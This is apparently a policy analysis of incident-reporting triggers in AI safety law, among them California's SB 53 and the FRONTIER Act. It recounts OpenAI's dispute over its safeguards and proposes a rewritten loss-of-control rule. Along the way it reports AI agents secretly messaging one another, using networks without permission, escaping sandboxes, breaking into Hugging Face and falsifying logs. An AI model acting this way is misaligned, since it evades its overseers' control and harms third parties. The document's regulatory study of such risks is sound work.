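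To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes giving a model to a third party for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. Some such exclusion is necessary because outside testers need access to a model before anyone can report what they found.

The definition does not mention "preview" or "experimental" releases, so neither label should exclude a release by itself. A developer could still use such a label to claim the exclusion. For example, it might offer a "research preview" to 200 companies for six months, ask for comments, and maintain that it is evaluating the model, even though the companies use it for ordinary work. The act does not say whose purpose counts, but the developer's argument becomes weaker the more customers pay for the preview.

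Developers used such labels before SB 53 existed. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, saying the release was experimental, and published one about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Under SB 53, that claim would depend on how many computing operations were used to train the model. OpenAI did publish a system card for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026.

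The FRONTIER Act would let a developer delay publishing its report on a model if it supplies the model under confidentiality obligations for security or national security reasons. The developer would still have to send the report to the under secretary by the time it supplied the model. The government would then know about the model, but the public might not see the report while every customer remained under such an obligation.

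SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to need a new report, so the company that has to report also sets part of the test for when a report is due. It could improve a model in ten small steps and conclude that none was substantial.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet SB 53 and EU rules, contains a related exception. OpenAI checks every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it does not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This saves work on a model about to be replaced, but a company that releases models often enough could use the exception repeatedly.

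The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a "significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a catastrophic-risk assessment necessary. Its examples are new fine-tuning options, published weights and new features. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, uses nearly the same examples but also covers updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability, which the bill's definition does not mention. A developer that retrained a model to be much better at hacking, and sold it in the same way as before, could argue that this was not a substantial modification. The under secretary would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria, but they would have to fit the definition.

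### Use inside the company

Under SB 53, a model that never leaves the company needs no transparency report, because the developer has not deployed it. However, a large frontier developer has a separate duty to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models.

The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The developer must tell the Office about the schedule in writing but does not need the Office's agreement. A two-year interval would probably not be reasonable, though it might take a court case to establish that. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have to agree to any schedule other than every three months.

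Even three months between summaries can be too long. The first OpenAI agent left a message for the others on 12 May 2026, and the agents broke into Hugging Face two months later. If OpenAI had sent a summary at the beginning of May, the next would not have been due until August, after the break-in.

The words "any assessment" also leave a gap, since a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The act partly closes this gap by requiring the developer's framework to describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews those assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally. The act does not define "extensively", so a developer might decide that a trial by one team of thirty engineers does not qualify.

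OpenAI's newer framework covers models deployed outside the company and, "in some cases" that it does not specify, internal models that might circumvent oversight. Under this wording, OpenAI does not have to assess every internal model, or the danger that an employee misuses one to plan an attack. California could object that the act requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use in general, and mentions circumvention only as an example.

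### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 lets a large developer choose its own capability thresholds and safeguards, then requires it to follow them. The first public test came on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework.

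The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and might sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

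The disagreement was about whether High cybersecurity capability alone required the safeguards, or only if the model also had "long-range autonomy". OpenAI defines that as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without human direction. Three passages in the framework are relevant.

| Passage in the framework | If High capability is enough | If autonomy is also needed |
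|---|---|---|
| The safeguards column for High cybersecurity requires misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" | The sentence has no other condition, so they are required | The safeguards deal with the risk in the neighbouring column and apply only where that risk exists |
| The risk column warns of models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | This explains why the safeguards matter | This sets the condition for them |
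| The entry on long-range autonomy requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | A High rating in any category requires the report | The entry concerns only models that have long-range autonomy |

OpenAI's reading is defensible. Under the framework, staff are supposed to choose safeguards by first identifying how harm could plausibly happen in a particular deployment. At the High level, the cybersecurity entry includes only one danger from a model acting on its own, and that one mentions autonomy.

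The framework also lists claims that a safeguards report might include about a misaligned model, and the first is that the model lacks autonomous capability. This suggests that OpenAI should have made that claim in a report and let its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, assess it. OpenAI could then cite a lack of autonomy to satisfy the requirement, but it could not skip the requirement for that reason.

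OpenAI conceded part of the point on the day of the release. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said the company had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and would clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that it did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from April 2025, had read the framework as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but added "probably". That qualifier gives some support to OpenAI's account of the wording, though the analysis also shows that OpenAI had ten months to clarify it.

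Both the wording and the model's capacity for long-range autonomy were uncertain. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for such autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated a lack of evidence on autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

According to the same system card, the US government's AI testing centre found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This is some evidence of sustained activity, but human experts had set the model to work, so it does not show that the model could carry out an attack undirected.

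OpenAI had some protection because it had been monitoring its internal models for five months. But it reviewed their activity after the fact, and admitted that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* contrasts this admission with the card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that it was activating the safeguards associated with a High rating.

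No regulator or court has publicly decided who was right. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) returned to the dispute after the July intrusions, because agents that escape a sandbox are close to what misalignment safeguards should prevent. By then OpenAI had named the Frontier Governance Framework as the one SB 53 requires. The disputed sentence is in the older document, so its legal force is now less certain.

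### The missing risk tiers

The newer framework led to a similar dispute in September. It sets out risk tiers from one to three for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. It also mentions a more exploratory approach to harmful manipulation. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in the system cards for its GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and accused it of three more violations. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. OpenAI had assessed the later models under the Preparedness Framework instead.

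The framework's wording is looser than the Midas Project's account of it. OpenAI promised to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so it could argue that publishing a tier was not appropriate for these models. The lack of published estimates for loss of control is harder to justify, because OpenAI says in the newer framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of that risk, and the Preparedness Framework has no such category. Either OpenAI made these estimates and SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of them, or it did not make them and does not seem to have followed its framework.

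The state has since acted, but mainly on other grounds. In late September the attorney general served a subpoena in his investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued OpenAI. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint does accuse OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, and it alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

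A company can avoid such disputes by promising less in its framework. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California still has to decide how much detail frameworks should contain. A detailed framework gives outsiders something to check, but each added detail is another promise the company could break.

### One number for capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this with perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A legislature could use the same measure to decide when a company must file a report.

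Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. As the model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to those that actually came next. Suppose a model gave the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. The model would get the same score if it treated four words as equally likely at each step.

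The measure is easy to compute, gives a single number and does not depend on a panel's opinion of what counts as dangerous. It also measures the finished model, so it could catch one that reached a high level with unusually little computation.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected that using it as a measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into networks without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

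The gaming problem affects any test that a company would prefer its model to fail. Making a model worse at predicting text is much easier than making it the best. A developer could submit a version trained so heavily for conversation that it predicts newspaper articles poorly, or argue for test passages on which its model does badly. Strict rules about which text and model version to use would help, but perplexity would still not measure hacking skill.

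Tests of dangerous abilities have the same weakness, which OpenAI's current methods partly address. In its biological tests, the company counts a refusal as a success when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for a lack of ability. Its Preparedness Framework also calls for testing versions of a model that rarely refuse, using the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI runs the tests and its own leaders decide what the results mean.

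### Which triggers are hardest to manipulate?

| Trigger | Easiest way to avoid it | What an outsider could check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Stop just short, or distil a larger model | Chips, electricity use and training records | Dangerous models that needed less computation |
| Release | Call it an evaluation, or improve an old model in small steps | Whether customers are using the model | Models used only inside the company |
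| Internal-use summary | Choose a long interval, or assess little | Very little without access to the company | Dangers that appear and cause harm between summaries |
| The company's own threshold | Write a vague condition and interpret it later | The published wording and any published results | Risks the company left out |
| Perplexity | Make the model predict text worse | The score, with access to the model | Skills that do not improve text prediction |

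Release is probably the hardest to manipulate when a model goes on general sale, because a company cannot sell it to millions of people unnoticed. Compute is the next hardest, because a training run on thousands of chips leaves records that an auditor could inspect, and a developer has to commit to most of the computation before it knows exactly how capable the model will be. Staying under the compute threshold can also mean accepting a weaker model, though distillation reduces the loss in capability.

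Neither trigger would have revealed much about the unreleased research model behind most of the July intrusions. A count of operations would have shown that the model was large, but not that its agents would escape. A test of long-range autonomy would have been more informative, but OpenAI had no robust test of this kind in February.

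## How can a trigger be written so that it is hard to read narrowly, and what does that cost?

A reporting duty is hard to avoid if its trigger describes events that an engineer could find in a log. The developer can then file without first judging intent or future danger. Legislators can also join conditions with "or" so that any one of them triggers a report, resolve doubt in favor of reporting, count related events together, and disregard any arrangement made to avoid reporting. American law already uses nearly all these techniques. But they produce some unnecessary reports, and a badly designed duty can give companies a reason to test less. A broad trigger therefore works best when the first report is short and has few immediate consequences.

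### Events an engineer can see

To apply SB 53's deception category, a developer has to decide what its model was doing and to whom, and how much more likely a catastrophe has become. Arnold and Llerena think deception or loss of control should be enough to require a report, but neither should be necessary. They would have companies report information that is unexpected, shows advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, or reveals a failure of safety or security.

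Those are sensible aims, but a lawyer could read "unexpected" as narrowly as "hostilities". A developer that has watched its models cheat for a year can argue that it expected them to cheat again. The law has to name the events themselves, such as a model connecting to a network it had no permission to use, or a log recording a different command from the one the computer ran. California's rule on hard braking by self-driving test cars does this, since anyone with the car's data can check whether it slowed by 3 metres per second.

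Wei and Heim note that a law can define incidents by their outcomes, by how a system behaved or by which procedures someone broke. SB 53 relies mainly on outcomes, which usually appear last. The developer is well placed to see the system's behaviour and any broken procedures earlier.

A list of reportable events will miss any that its drafters didn't foresee, so drafters usually add a vaguer category at the end. Companies will argue about what that category covers, but even if they win, they must still report the events specifically listed.

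### "And", "or" and injury

Suppose a duty has four conditions, and for each one a developer has a 30% chance of persuading a court that the event doesn't meet it. If the law joins the conditions with "and", the developer needs to win on only one, so its chance of escaping the duty is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. If the law joins them with "or", the developer must win on all four, and its chance falls to 0.3^4, or less than 1%. This assumes the four disputes are independent, which they rarely are, but the difference would be large anyway.

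The federal government's pending rule on cyberattacks uses "or". Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 and left much of the detail to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, explain that under CISA's 2024 proposal an incident would qualify if it had any one of four effects:

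- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability;
- a serious effect on safety and resilience;
- a significant disruption of operations; or
- a significant compromise of a third party.

If a rule lists several triggers joined by "or", a company could successfully argue that its data loss was not "substantial" and still have to report because its factory had stopped for a week. But each trigger contains an adjective whose meaning a lawyer can dispute, so the "or" reduces the room for narrow readings without removing it.

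Requiring an injury before an incident must be reported delays the report until much of its value is gone. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, late amendments to the bill made stolen weights reportable only if death or bodily injury resulted, so removing that condition would partly restore an earlier version.

Data-breach law shows that a reporting duty can work without requiring injury. Companies must notify Californians when an unauthorised person acquires their unencrypted personal data, even if that person never uses it. California's law exempts employees who acquire the data in good faith for the company's purposes, provided they do not misuse it or pass it on. The FRONTIER Act would make an employee's brief, harmless look at a weights file reportable. An AI law could avoid this problem by applying California's exception to model weights, with very little rewording.

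### Near misses and the fear of a flood

Most of the events a regulator could learn from hurt nobody. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that rate, an industry with three harmful events a year would have up to 900 near misses to report.

Older industries mostly collect reports of near misses through voluntary systems. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent more than two million reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The railways copied the design, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in healthcare also missed incidents.

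AI developers probably resemble the railways more than the airlines here. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete intensely, are reluctant to share technical data and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. A legislature that wants to hear about near misses may therefore have to require reports of at least the most informative ones, such as a model's escape from its sandbox.

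Companies object that broad duties give authorities more reports than they can handle, and the experience of banks partly supports this. A US bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involves certain kinds of crime. The bank risks a large fine if it fails to file a required report, but almost nothing if it reports an innocent customer. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, received about 4.6 million in the 2023 financial year. In *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute surveyed 19 banks and found that law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of their reports.

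The 4% figure overstates the waste. The Bank Policy Institute lobbies for banks, which would like to file fewer reports, and investigators can search the database years later without telling the bank. But banks do have an incentive to over-report, which the economist Előd Takáts modelled in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, as the fine for failing to report rises, banks report transactions they barely suspect, until the authorities can no longer tell from the reports which ones worried the bank.

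European data-protection law has had a milder version of the problem. Companies must notify a regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 notifications a day in the year to January 2025. In the law's first months, Britain's regulator took about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and in roughly a third of them the caller decided, after talking to staff, that no report was required. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to require notification only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and to extend the deadline to 96 hours. Too many trivial reports can thus lead legislators to narrow a reporting duty.

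Numbers like these do not carry over directly to AI, because there are so few frontier developers. If 20 of them each filed a report every week, the state would receive 1,040 a year, about as many as European regulators receive every three days. The risk is that a law might count each agent's actions as a separate event. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and such a law could turn one failure like that into thousands of reports.

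### The dispute over the cyber rule

The same objection has dominated the debate over CISA's rule, which would cover far more organisations than any frontier AI law. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* reports an estimate of 316,244 entities in 16 sectors. The rule would cover any organisation in those sectors that is too large to count as a small business or meets a criterion specific to its sector.

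CISA held public meetings on the proposal in June 2026. Several participants told the agency that its definition of an incident would produce too many reports of little value, and many wanted it to stop using size to decide who must report. According to Fein and colleagues, officials responded by repeatedly asking for proposed wording, examples or objective criteria. This was a good response, because critics who have to propose a narrower definition must also say which incidents the government should not hear about.

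CISA expected about 210,000 reports over eleven years, fewer than one for each organisation covered, which makes a flood of reports look less likely. But an agency may underestimate how many reports nervous lawyers will file, and the bank and data-breach figures suggest that lawyers file readily when in doubt.

The complaint about duplication is better founded. The 2022 law excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it has already given another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable. But this exception applies only if the two agencies have agreed to share reports, and CISA's proposal did not identify any existing reporting requirement that would qualify. A hospital chain could therefore have to describe one attack to several regulators while its staff were still restoring its computers.

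The rule had not taken effect by late 2026. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025. It sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and that version was still pending there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a note from the law firm Wiley, points out that the final text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how far CISA has narrowed it.

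A broad duty therefore gives more companies a reason to fight it, and the fight can postpone every report. Here, a partial government shutdown also contributed to the delay by holding up the public meetings.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with a narrow list of severe AI incidents and widening it as the agency learns to handle reports. It cites a drug-safety programme at the Food and Drug Administration that grew in this way. This advice doesn't favour SB 53, because a trigger can name only a few kinds of event and still be easy to meet. The paper's narrow list includes security breaches and malicious behaviour that emerges unexpectedly in a model, and it would very probably have covered the July intrusions.

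If the list starts narrow, somebody also has to widen it later. Gailmard and colleagues suggest periodic reviews, expiry dates that force legislators to revisit the subject, and giving an agency the power to revise the definitions.

### Who bears the doubt

Under most reporting laws, a company that cannot tell whether an event qualifies does not report it. US health-data rules used to work much like this. From 2009, hospitals and insurers had to report a breach only if it posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm to the patient. The Department of Health and Human Services concluded that some of them had applied a higher threshold than it intended, and replaced the test in 2013.

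Under the 2013 rule, a hospital must treat any impermissible use or disclosure of patient data as a breach unless it can show a low probability that the data were compromised. It must consider at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the data were, who received them, whether anyone acquired or viewed them, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. The rule exempts some honest mistakes, such as a doctor sending a file to the wrong colleague in the same hospital.

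The change matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose an AI agent's activity log has a two-hour gap, and a firewall record suggests that the agent may have reached the internet during it. Because of the gap, the developer can truthfully say under SB 53 that it has not discovered an incident. A presumption would require the developer to report, because it cannot show that the agent stayed off the internet. A company that keeps fewer records for fear of lawsuits would therefore have to file more reports.

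The health-data rules also specify whose knowledge counts, which the FRONTIER Act leaves open. The reporting clock starts when any staff member, other than the person responsible for the breach, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. A nurse who notices that a laptop is missing starts the clock for the hospital. Under the same rule, the OpenAI team that saw agents using the internet in May 2026 would have started the clock for OpenAI.

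Under a presumption, the company still judges what counts as a "low probability", and it can commission a memo that reaches the convenient answer. But the memo leaves a dated record of the company's reasons, which may look poor in hindsight. The drawback is that companies keep having to write memos about events that were never dangerous.

### Splitting one event into many

Any numerical threshold gives people a reason to stay below it, and a lot can go unreported below it. In the US, for example, the State Department must notify Congress before it approves large arms transfers to most countries, and legislators can then try to block them. For countries outside a group of close allies, the thresholds are $14 million for major defence equipment and $50 million for other items.

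During the war in Yemen, members of Congress informally held up sales of guided bombs and related items to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, mainly because Saudi-led air strikes were killing many civilians. In May 2019 the secretary of state declared an emergency and pushed through 22 transfers worth about $8.1 billion. Congress passed three bills to stop them, and President Trump vetoed all three.

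The smaller transfers received much less attention. State Department OIG's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) found that the department had approved 4,221 below-threshold transfers to the two countries since January 2017, worth an estimated $11.2 billion, more than the emergency package. They averaged only about $2.7 million each. Some contained components for guided munitions, the kind of item Congress was holding up in larger sales. An under secretary told the secretary of state in 2018 and 2019 that the department intended to approve more of these despite the holds.

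The State Department OIG found these approvals consistent with the law and did not find that anyone had split a large sale to avoid notifying Congress. Armed forces buy spare parts in small lots for ordinary reasons. The department replied that the holds were informal and non-binding, and that it had never aligned its smaller approvals with them. The law did not require the department to add up the transfers, so Congress was in the same position whether or not anyone had split them on purpose.

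Banking law requires a bank to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If the bank knows that several transactions on one business day are by or for the same person, it must treat them as one. A customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon therefore triggers a report.

A customer could still avoid the report by waiting until the next day, so Congress also made it a crime to "structure" transactions to evade it. The Supreme Court read that offence narrowly in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and had gone from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each. The court reversed his conviction because the government had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year.

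The stricter offence caught many people with nothing to hide. Some small businesses deposited their takings in amounts below $10,000, and the tax authorities seized their accounts. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the money had come from legal sources in about 91% of the cases sampled. Congress restricted these seizures in 2019.

Merger law offers a gentler model. Companies must notify the government before large mergers. Under a long-standing rule, the authorities disregard any device the parties use to avoid notifying and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The rule can work without sending anyone to prison, because its main effect is that the company still has to file the report it tried to avoid.

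An AI law could combine the bank rule and the merger rule by counting events as one incident if they involve the same model and a common cause within 90 days. Ten such cyberattacks costing $200 million each would then count as a single $2 billion incident. This would also reduce the number of reports, because hundreds of agents attacking one company would produce one report with updates.

A clause modelled on the merger rule would also block some ways of avoiding a computing threshold. If a company split one training run between two subsidiaries to keep each below 10^26 operations, regulators would add the halves together. The clause would not reach a company that stopped training a day early, because that company did build a smaller model. It would be hard to apply when a company had both business and legal reasons for what it did, which will be most of the time.

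### What the first report sets in motion

Presidents report attacks fairly readily until a report could end the operation. A legislature that wants candid reports from AI companies should therefore be careful about the consequences it attaches to reporting.

CISA's law exempts reports from freedom of information requests, preserves legal privilege and prohibits regulators from bringing enforcement action based on the reports' contents. In one survey of doctors cited by Wei and Heim, 72% said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. People do not always do what they say they would, but the answer is consistent with the success of the aviation reporting system.

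Protection of this kind makes it harder to hold companies to account. A company that has behaved recklessly could file quickly in the hope of putting the facts out of a regulator's reach. The protection should therefore apply to the report and not to the underlying events, so that the state could still punish the company using its emails, its logs or evidence from its victims. The FRONTIER Act could similarly stop the secretary of commerce from suspending a model based on a first notice alone. That limit would need an exception for imminent danger, and some companies would not report for fear that the exception would be used against them.

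A short first notice makes a broad trigger less burdensome. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary federal system for AI incidents, with a form that would require as little information as possible and let companies give as much as they wanted. The same approach suits a mandatory first notice, which might contain only the date, the model, the systems affected and a telephone number. Arnold and Llerena would let the company file a fuller report after it has dealt with the emergency, and would leave many less urgent events to periodic reports.

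Periodic reports can also reduce the incentive to avoid testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to skip or weaken a risk assessment if it would have nothing to report without one. A developer that never tests its model for hacking ability has no alarming result to disclose, which could help it legally but endanger the public.

The law can respond by setting a minimum amount of testing, so that a company gains nothing by avoiding tests. It can also have companies report results from properly contained tests in a quarterly summary rather than urgently. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some of this information. They also cite METR's argument that regular reports reduce the temptation to rush an assessment just before a release. The minimum would need updating, though, and a company under pressure might do no more testing than it requires.

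Companies can also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Courts are stricter when a law makes a company give an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a requirement to assess and report the risk that children would see harmful material online.

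An AI developer could cite both cases against a duty to tell the state how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe. It would have a weaker argument against a duty to report that somebody had copied the model's weights. Even that duty might not survive a challenge, because the protection in *Zauderer* arose from advertising and judges disagree about how far it extends. But wording that is hard to read narrowly also helps a duty withstand such challenges, since both problems come from asking the company for a judgement.

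### One category rewritten

The loss-of-control category in SB 53 is short enough to rewrite in full. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill gives it as "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". A replacement could read as follows:

> A developer must report a loss of control. A loss of control occurs if any one of these events happens during training, testing, internal use or public use, whether or not anyone suffers harm:
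>
> (a) the model uses a computer system, network or account without permission;
>
> (b) the model disables, alters or falsifies a log, monitor or credential that the developer uses to observe or restrict it;
>
> (c) any person or model copies or alters the model's weights without permission;
>
> (d) the developer tries to stop the model, and the model is still running ten minutes later; or
>
> (e) the developer loses control of the model in any other way, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

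Item (e) keeps the old wording at the end, so the new version covers everything the old one did. A few further rules would have to accompany the list:

- **Permission.** It must be in writing, predate the event and name the system or the weights. A developer cannot give permission to use somebody else's system.
- **Tests.** Items (a) and (b) do not apply to behaviour that the developer described in writing before a test, if all its effects stay within an isolated environment built for that test. The developer counts such behaviour in a quarterly summary.
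- **Doubt.** If there is evidence that a listed event may have happened, the developer must report it unless it can show that the event probably did not happen.
- **Related events.** Events with the same model and a common cause within 90 days are one incident.
- **Avoidance.** The state disregards any arrangement that a developer makes in order to avoid a report.
- **Timing.** The developer sends a short notice within 72 hours of any employee learning of the event. If the event stayed within the developer's own systems, hurt nobody and left the weights alone, it can go in the quarterly summary instead.

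The table applies both versions to one real event and four invented ones. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

| Event | Current loss-of-control wording | Replacement | How a developer might still avoid a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Not reportable, because nobody suffered an injury | Reportable under (a), with the first notice due around 29 May | Argue that the team that saw the internet access in May thought the agents had permission |
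| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable under (c) within 72 hours | Argue that the contractor who made the copy had written permission |
| A model falsifies a log in a test built to see whether it would | Not reportable | No notice, but one entry in the quarterly summary | Describe every test in advance as a test of all bad behaviour |
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot into writing an obscene limerick | Not reportable | Not reportable, because no listed event occurred | No argument needed |
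| A faulty update takes a chatbot offline for six hours | Not reportable | Not reportable | No argument needed, unless the model caused the outage |

The date in the first row is counted from the unauthorised internet access in late May, with an employee's knowledge treated as the company's. A brief notice might not have prevented the break-in, but whoever received it would have had to ask what the agents were doing online, and OpenAI would have had to find out.

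The replacement might not have covered the agents' first messages to one another earlier that month. The agents left those messages on an internal service that nobody meant to be a message board. If they had permission in writing to use the service, leaving messages there would not have been a listed event. A drafter could extend item (a) to any unintended use of a system, but whether a use was unintended would again depend on what the developer had in mind.

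The outage in the last row has an innocent cause, but the agents caused the one at OpenAI in July. A developer that treats an outage as a routine fault may never check whether a model caused it. The rule about doubt helps only if somebody has evidence that points to a model, such as a strange pattern of requests in the server logs.

The reference to permission is the part most likely to be read narrowly. A company could issue a written permission each January that named every server it owned, and item (a) would then never apply inside the company. A court might disregard the permission under the avoidance rule if the company had written it to escape reports, but would probably uphold it if the company had written it to save its engineers time. Requiring a separate permission for each test would prevent this, but it would create a lot of paperwork for researchers who start dozens of tests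 a day.

The test rule has a similar weakness. A developer could write "the model may attempt any harmful action" at the top of every test plan. The developer would still have to report any effects outside the isolated environment, because the rule exempts only behaviour whose effects stay inside it. But the public authorities would see the exempted behaviour only as a number in a quarterly table, where a model that falsified its logs in 400 tests might appear as a single line.

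The replacement still covers only a "frontier model", which leaves one gap. None of the items would apply if a small distilled model, trained with too little computation to count as a frontier model, escaped and broke into a company. A legislature could close the gap by covering any model that a frontier developer runs, but those developers would then also have to report on thousands of minor systems, such as spam filters.

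The volume of reports looks manageable if the rule covers only frontier models. California alleges about 80 losses of control in its complaint against OpenAI. If each was a listed event with its own cause and reached outside the company, the state would have received about 80 short notices, and a handful of competent staff could read them all.

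## Who should decide whether an incident is reportable, and who should check?

Someone has to decide whether a trigger term covers an event, however carefully legislators write the term. Even under the rewritten loss-of-control category, someone must decide whether an agent had permission to use a network. SB 53 leaves such decisions to the developer, which need not tell anyone when it decides that an event is not reportable. Splitting the decision is safer. The developer would send a short notice of every event on a fixed list and record its reasons for not reporting other events, and someone outside its control would read those records.

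### Four ways to allocate the decision

| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Hours, if it wants to | The best knowledge of its own systems | To decide that nothing reportable happened, since nobody will see the decision |
| The developer, with a written reason for each decision not to report | Nearly as fast | The same | The same, but a bad reason may come back to embarrass it |
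| An independent officer or outside assessor | Days, or longer without access to the logs | Good with full access, poor without it | Depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the assessor |
| The regulator, after a short notice of every candidate event | The notice is fast, the decision may take weeks | Weak on one company's systems, better on patterns across companies | Gains nothing from a company's silence, but may want less work or less political trouble |

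Article 33(5) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to document every personal data breach, including those they do not report. A company must record the facts, the effects and its response so that the regulator can check its compliance. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, recommend that companies also record why they decided not to notify. Regulators sometimes enforce the record-keeping duty. In December 2020, Ireland's regulator fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a breach late and documenting it inadequately.

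SB 53 has no such requirement. If it did, OpenAI's log for 26 May 2026 might have contained the entry "Agent reached the internet without permission. No injury, so no report." OpenAI would have been applying SB 53's loss-of-control category correctly. But a state official who read a few dozen such entries would have learned, well before the attack on Hugging Face, that the definition left out the events that mattered. Officials can therefore use a log to detect a definition that is too narrow, as well as one that is being read too narrowly.

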